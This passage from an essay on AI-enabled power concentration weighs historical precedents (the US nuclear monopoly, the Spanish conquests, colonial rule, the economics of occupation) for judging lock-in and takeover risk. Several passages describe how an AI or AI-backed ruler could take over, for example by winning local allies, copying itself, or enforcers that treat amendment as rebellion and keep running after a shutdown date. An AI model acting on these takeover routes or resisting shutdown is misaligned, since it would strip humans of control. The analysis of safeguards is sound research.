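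A ruler could achieve lock-in in stages, without planning a thousand years ahead. Forethought describes a government that can stay in power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and uses those to secure forty more. It calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government had a 90% chance of surviving each stage, it would have a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, which would last about 10,000 years in total. If it could also halve its risk of failure with each new stage, its chance of surviving forever would be about 81%.

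An assessor should look at whether a dominant party is getting harder to remove, as well as how strong it is now. A government may be dominant only for a while if it wins a war but still holds elections it could lose, depends on foreign chips and needs human soldiers. The same government would be much more worrying if it used its first few years of dominance to replace the soldiers, make its own chips and claim most of the solar system's resources.

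An assessor can also ask what would happen if the ruler died. If several factions would compete for power, control probably depends on one person. If AI systems would keep enforcing the ruler's orders, control could last much longer. The assessor should find out who can change those systems' goals, whether anyone has tested the procedure, and whether the ruler can block it. A constitution that allows amendments offers little protection if the AI enforcing it would treat an attempt to amend it as rebellion.

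Governments can make lock-in less likely by putting end dates on emergency powers and on the authority they give to AI enforcers. An extension should need approval from people the ruler can't dismiss, and the AI systems should shut down without that approval. Officials would need to test the shutdown while they could still physically cut off the systems' electricity, because the software might keep running past its end date.

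## How the same questions come out for past power gaps

Several past powers had leads that looked overwhelming at the time. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs for four years but did not use them to conquer any country. Spanish adventurers with a few hundred men took over two empires. European states dominated most of the world's land by 1914, then lost nearly all of their colonies within a lifetime.

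### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. This four-year lead was far longer than any AI company has today, but for most of it the United States had very few bombs. The official count below comes from the Department of Energy (1993), and the other count comes from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

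| Year | Official count | Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

In early 1947, the U.S. nuclear stockpile probably consisted of parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled. According to *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013), the government didn't release its early figures until 1993, so for decades outsiders could only guess how large the gap had been.

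The American military also needed much besides atomic bombs, including other countries' airfields to use them effectively. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes the first plan for a war with the Soviet Union, code-named Pincher. Bombers would fly from Britain, Egypt and India to destroy Soviet industry, and the United States would mobilise an army to invade if bombing was not enough.

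In 1949, a military study called the Harmon Report estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but might also make the Soviet people more determined to fight. The historian Holloway notes that the report found the attacks unlikely to defeat the Soviet Union, and that planners built this assumption into their next emergency war plan. By the official count, the United States had only 50 bombs in 1948, too few to hit all seventy cities.

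The Soviet Union could also retaliate without atomic bombs, because its army could overrun much of Western Europe. A commenter on Grace's post adds that the country had recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity to the Germans in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would probably not have crippled it.

### Who wanted a preventive war

Some senior Americans still wanted to attack before the Soviet Union could build up an arsenal. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, argued that destroying an enemy's forces before it could use them was defence, not aggression. Admiral Ralph Ofstie advocated preventive war in a classified memo. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the country should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace."

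The idea also reached the president through official channels. In 1947, the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended that the United States be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the board's report to the White House, they bracketed the paragraphs containing this recommendation so that President Truman would consider them carefully.

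Truman rejected preventive war and later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." The Air Force removed Anderson from his post after he recommended such a war to a reporter in 1950. Gentile gives two main reasons why preventive war never became official policy. Many Americans believed that their country should never strike first, and nobody could say what would justify an attack. Hostile speeches did not seem to be enough, and it was unclear whether a Soviet bomb would be.

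The case for attacking also depended on how much destruction a war was expected to cause. Suppose the Soviet bomb would reduce America's chance of winning a war by 20 percentage points. Under Powell's condition, a patient American government would have attacked if war destroyed 10% of what was at stake (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which is more than 0.1), but not if it destroyed 30% (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, which is less than 0.3). A study that predicted a long war for Europe therefore weakened the case for attacking, even though the American lead was unchanged.

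### Why the later superiority went unused

The stockpile grew fastest after the monopoly ended, reaching 841 weapons in 1952. MacKenzie's *Nuclear War Planning and Strategies of Nuclear Coercion* quotes a naval officer's notes on a briefing by Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers. The officer's impression was that the planned attack would leave Russia "a smoking, radiating ruin at the end of two hours."

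The historian Marc Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, explains why the United States did not use this superiority to push the Soviet Union back. A 1950 strategy document, NSC-68, had proposed doing so by building a military advantage so large that the Soviets would retreat from territory they controlled without a fight. Secretary of State Dean Acheson shared this view, but the new weapons took two years to change the military balance, and by then the Truman administration was about to leave office. Under Eisenhower, important officials opposed an aggressive policy, and by the end of 1954 the government had settled for a defensive one.

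On this account, the United States had leaders who wanted to use a decisive advantage before it had one, and more cautious leaders once its position was much stronger. That was partly luck, since a different election or a faster build-up could have given willing leaders the weapons they needed. Trachtenberg's later work makes the luck look more important. Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, report his argument that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars had realised. Betts praises him for admitting that the evidence changed his mind, but thinks he is a little too sympathetic to the logic of such wars.

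VPM's *The Failure of Rollback and Preventive War* (2006) argues that restraint proved right, because the Soviet Union was always weaker than it seemed and eventually collapsed on its own. This is a good reason to think that frightened leaders exaggerate the danger of waiting. But Truman could not have known how the Cold War would end, and if it had ended in nuclear war, the same restraint might look like a terrible mistake.

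The American nuclear monopoly ended within four years because the technology spread. Until then, a shortage of bombs, the threat to Western Europe, and its leaders' reluctance to kill millions of people held the United States back. AI could weaken all three restraints. A leader can copy software much faster than it could make plutonium in 1947, and an AI-controlled army might occupy a country, while bombs could only ruin it. A misaligned AI might not share Truman's reluctance. But today's rivals already have nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union then lacked.

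### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests are the most commonly cited evidence that a small party can take over a large one. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo uses them to dispute the idea that an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. He took his figures from Wikipedia and later read several history books, which he says supported his conclusions.

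Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, and over 200,000 lived in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés gained allies on the way there, entered the city as a guest, and took the emperor hostage. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. In 1520, the people of Tenochtitlan drove him out with heavy losses. He took shelter in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, while smallpox spread through the region. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, and they captured the city.

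Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. A plague had killed the previous emperor, and two of his sons had just fought a civil war. Pizarro invited the winner, Atahualpa, to a meeting, ambushed his attendants and captured him. Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa for months, then killed him and ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital. The Spanish did not fully control the region until 1572.

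Kokotajlo thinks better weapons were necessary for the Spanish conquests but not enough. Spanish guns took about two minutes to reload, and many soldiers swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. He suspects the conquerors' other advantage was experience. Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, but Atahualpa had never dealt with conquistadors. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as a process of persuading people to obey. Each victory attracts allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to beat everyone at once.

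### Disease and local allies

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objected that disease was the main cause. Smallpox and other European diseases eventually killed most of the population of the Americas. People in Africa had immunity to the same diseases, and Europeans could not conquer most of the continent until the late nineteenth century.

Kokotajlo replied that if a small force can conquer a region 10,000 times its size after disease has killed 90% of the people there, it has still beaten a population 1,000 times its size. He also pointed out that Cortés had captured the emperor and won over the Tlaxcalans before smallpox arrived. His third example, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, seized ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and without help from a plague. However, Afonso took harbours and left the large inland empires alone.

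Kokotajlo and Barnett disagree mainly about how much power a society loses when it loses most of its people. Kokotajlo assumes that losing 90% of the population removes about 90% of the society's power, while Barnett thinks it could remove nearly all of that power, because nobody would know whose orders to follow. Barnett's view seems more plausible for an empire whose commanders have died, but it doesn't explain Cortés's success before the epidemic.

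The local allies are a more serious problem for the comparison. By the figures above, Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlan. A reader of Kokotajlo's talk, citing *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, argues that rival peoples were already looking for allies against each other. The Tlaxcalans may have seen themselves as using the Spanish to win their own war. For years after the city fell, the Spanish governed through local elites and the existing tribute system, and took a very long time to gain direct control.

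So the conquests show that a small party can join a war between larger ones and end up ruling both sides, not that 500 men could defeat millions by themselves. Winning through allies may be more worrying, because the Tlaxcalans had a good chance to kill Cortés when he arrived beaten and needing shelter, but helped him instead. The Spanish later broke treaties with their allies, although Tlaxcala kept some privileges.

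In Mexico, the invaders' dependence on other people should have been the strongest constraint on them, but it failed because those people were divided. An assessor of a modern power gap should therefore ask which of the weaker parties might invite the strong one in. Rivals could reduce the danger by agreeing in advance not to give an AI, or a country with far better AI, command of their forces in a war against each other.

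Two differences make the comparison less worrying. The Aztecs had no warning, while people have spent decades discussing AI takeover. The Spanish brought their own bodies and weapons, while an AI would begin on computers that people own and can switch off. But an AI could add to its forces faster than Cortés, who had to wait for ships, because it could copy itself.

### European colonial expansion

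Europeans controlled about 35% of the world's land in 1800 and over 84% in 1914, according to the historian Daniel Headrick's *The Tools of Empire* (1981). These figures include former colonies ruled by people of European descent, such as the United States. Headrick credits this expansion to steamships, quinine against malaria, and guns that soldiers could reload quickly. At the Battle of Omdurman in 1898, about 11,000 Sudanese died, compared with fewer than 50 on the British and Egyptian side.

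A company can conquer a country, but its own government may later take control of it. In 1757, the East India Company won the Battle of Plassey in Bengal after Robert Clive persuaded an enemy commander, Mir Jafar, to change sides. The company made £2.5 million from the victory, and in 1765 it gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It later ruled much of India with its own army. The British government took over in 1858, after a huge revolt that began among the company's Indian soldiers.

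Europeans did not conquer everywhere they could reach:

| Place | What the stronger powers did | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| India | Britain ruled most of it directly and the rest through princes | Independence in 1947 |
| Algeria | France invaded in 1830 and sent settlers | Independence in 1962, after an eight-year war |
| China | Britain and others forced open its ports from 1842 and limited its tariffs | Britain and the United States gave up their legal privileges in 1943 |
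| Japan | The United States forced it to open ports in 1854 | It modernised its army and regained control of its tariffs in 1911 |
| Siam (Thailand) | Britain and France took territory from it but left the rest between their colonies | It remained independent |
| Ethiopia | Italy invaded and lost in 1896 | Italy occupied it from 1936 to 1941 |

Different constraints protected the countries that stayed independent. Ethiopia had modern rifles and a large army, while Siam benefited from the rivalry between Britain and France. Japan used the available time to copy Western technology and institutions. In China, foreign powers could get much of the trade they wanted without paying to govern the country. China kept its emperor but could not set its own tariffs, so it lost some of its independence without being conquered.

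How colonisers treated people depended partly on what they wanted from them. British rulers in India wanted taxes, soldiers and trade, so they had an encompassing interest in their subjects, but repeated famines showed that it was weak. In Australia and much of North America, settlers mainly wanted land and did not need the inhabitants' labour. They drove the inhabitants out or killed them. The historian Patrick Wolfe made this distinction in a 2006 article on settler colonialism. The settler colonies are the most worrying precedent for AI, which could make everyone's land worth more to an invader than their labour.

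Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, also sees the devastation of indigenous societies as the closest precedent for the worst outcome of AI, which he treats as an unlikely extreme. His milder example comes from within one country, Japan, where the samurai were superb swordsmen but lost their place in society once conscripted peasants had modern rifles.

### Why colonial rule ended

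Colonial rule ended mainly because the rulers still needed the people they ruled. Around 1900, Britain governed nearly 300 million people in India with about a thousand senior civil servants and fewer than 100,000 British soldiers. Indians did most of the other work and made up most of the army. After the Second World War, Britain was deeply in debt and faced a mass movement for independence. In 1946, sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied, and British commanders could no longer be sure that Indian troops would obey them. Britain left the following year.

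Technology had also spread. In Algeria and Vietnam, rebels had modern rifles and foreign support, and voters in France grew tired of paying for the wars. Seventeen African countries became independent in 1960 alone. The empires fell even though Europe remained far richer than its colonies, which suggests that a large gap in wealth is not enough to keep control.

The comparison with AI is least reassuring here, because a ruler with robot soldiers and automated offices would not have needed Indian sailors or clerks. Rebels would still need a source of weapons, and a single world power could keep them from having one.

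### Whether conquest pays

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman found that a ruthless occupier could often extract a great deal from a modern economy. Many writers since the early twentieth century have argued that such conquest is pointless, because a modern economy's wealth depends on skilled people who will not work willingly for an invader. Liberman tested this argument against Germany's occupations in both world wars, France's occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, Japan's empire in Asia and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe. Occupiers could extract so much because modern societies are rich and their people depend on wages, electricity and food deliveries that an occupier can cut off. These societies are also easier to police when the occupier controls records, railways and telephones.

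Occupied France is the clearest example. The economists Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White estimate that France paid Germany more than a third of French output in 1941 and 1942, and more than half in 1943.

Whether this is profitable depends on what the occupier spends. Suppose a country produces 100 a year, and an occupier takes 35 and spends 5 on policing, leaving 30. If the war cost 90, the occupier breaks even after three years. If resistance cuts output to 70 and raises policing costs to 20, taking the same 35% leaves 4.5 a year, and breaking even takes 20 years.

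There are good objections to applying Liberman's finding to every conquest:

- **Production has changed.** In *Producing Security* (2005), the political scientist Stephen Brooks argues that advanced economies now depend more on knowledge and on factories scattered across many countries, so an invader gets less by seizing any one of them.
- **Others fight back.** Germany profited from occupying France, but its conquests helped create the coalition that destroyed it.
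- **Gains can shrink.** The Soviet Union took a lot from Eastern Europe after 1945, but by the 1970s it was supplying the region with cheap oil, and its empire had become expensive.
- **The winners may not be the people who pay.** Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback found in *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986) that wealthy investors gained from the British Empire while British taxpayers paid for much of its defence.

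AI could weaken the first of these objections most. An invader whose machines had the necessary skills would need fewer local engineers, and automated surveillance could make policing cheaper. But a captured chip factory would still need parts and materials from abroad. Davis and Huttenback's finding suggests a different danger, which is that a small group controlling an AI-equipped army might profit from a conquest that made its own country poorer.

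### Famous conquests and forgotten restraint

People who use history to judge a power gap usually start with the conquests they remember. Suppose there had been 200 extreme power gaps, and the stronger side conquered the weaker in 20 of them. If historians wrote about 90% of the conquests but only 5% of the cases of restraint, readers would find 18 conquests and 9 cases of restraint. They would think conquest happened two-thirds of the time, when the true rate was one in ten.

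Kokotajlo tried to guard against this. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be similar stories from the same period, and then found Afonso. But he was looking for successes, so he could not learn how often such attempts failed. In his talk, he estimated that another six to twelve expeditions wandered around the Americas without finding much, and that their members died of starvation or other causes. If so, Cortés and Pizarro led two of 8 to 14 expeditions, a success rate of between one in seven and one in four. That rate is only a rough guide, since most of the failed expeditions never found an empire to attack.

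Records of restraint can also be secret or incomplete. The American Prospect (1994) observed that the usual history of nuclear deterrence seldom considers whether American leaders contemplated a first strike in the early 1960s. A government that considers an attack and decides against it has little reason to publish the discussion, which can hide both its restraint and how close it came to attacking. Peoples who were wiped out often left few records, so some conquests are also missing from the historical record.

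Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, warns that good historians embrace uncertainty and context, which disappoints officials who want clear lessons. An assessor can still reduce selection bias by choosing cases before looking at how they ended, for example by listing every pair of neighbours in a given century where one had ten times the other's wealth or troops. The list would include many uneventful decades that historians have written little about. The assessor could then check which constraints were present when the stronger side did attack.
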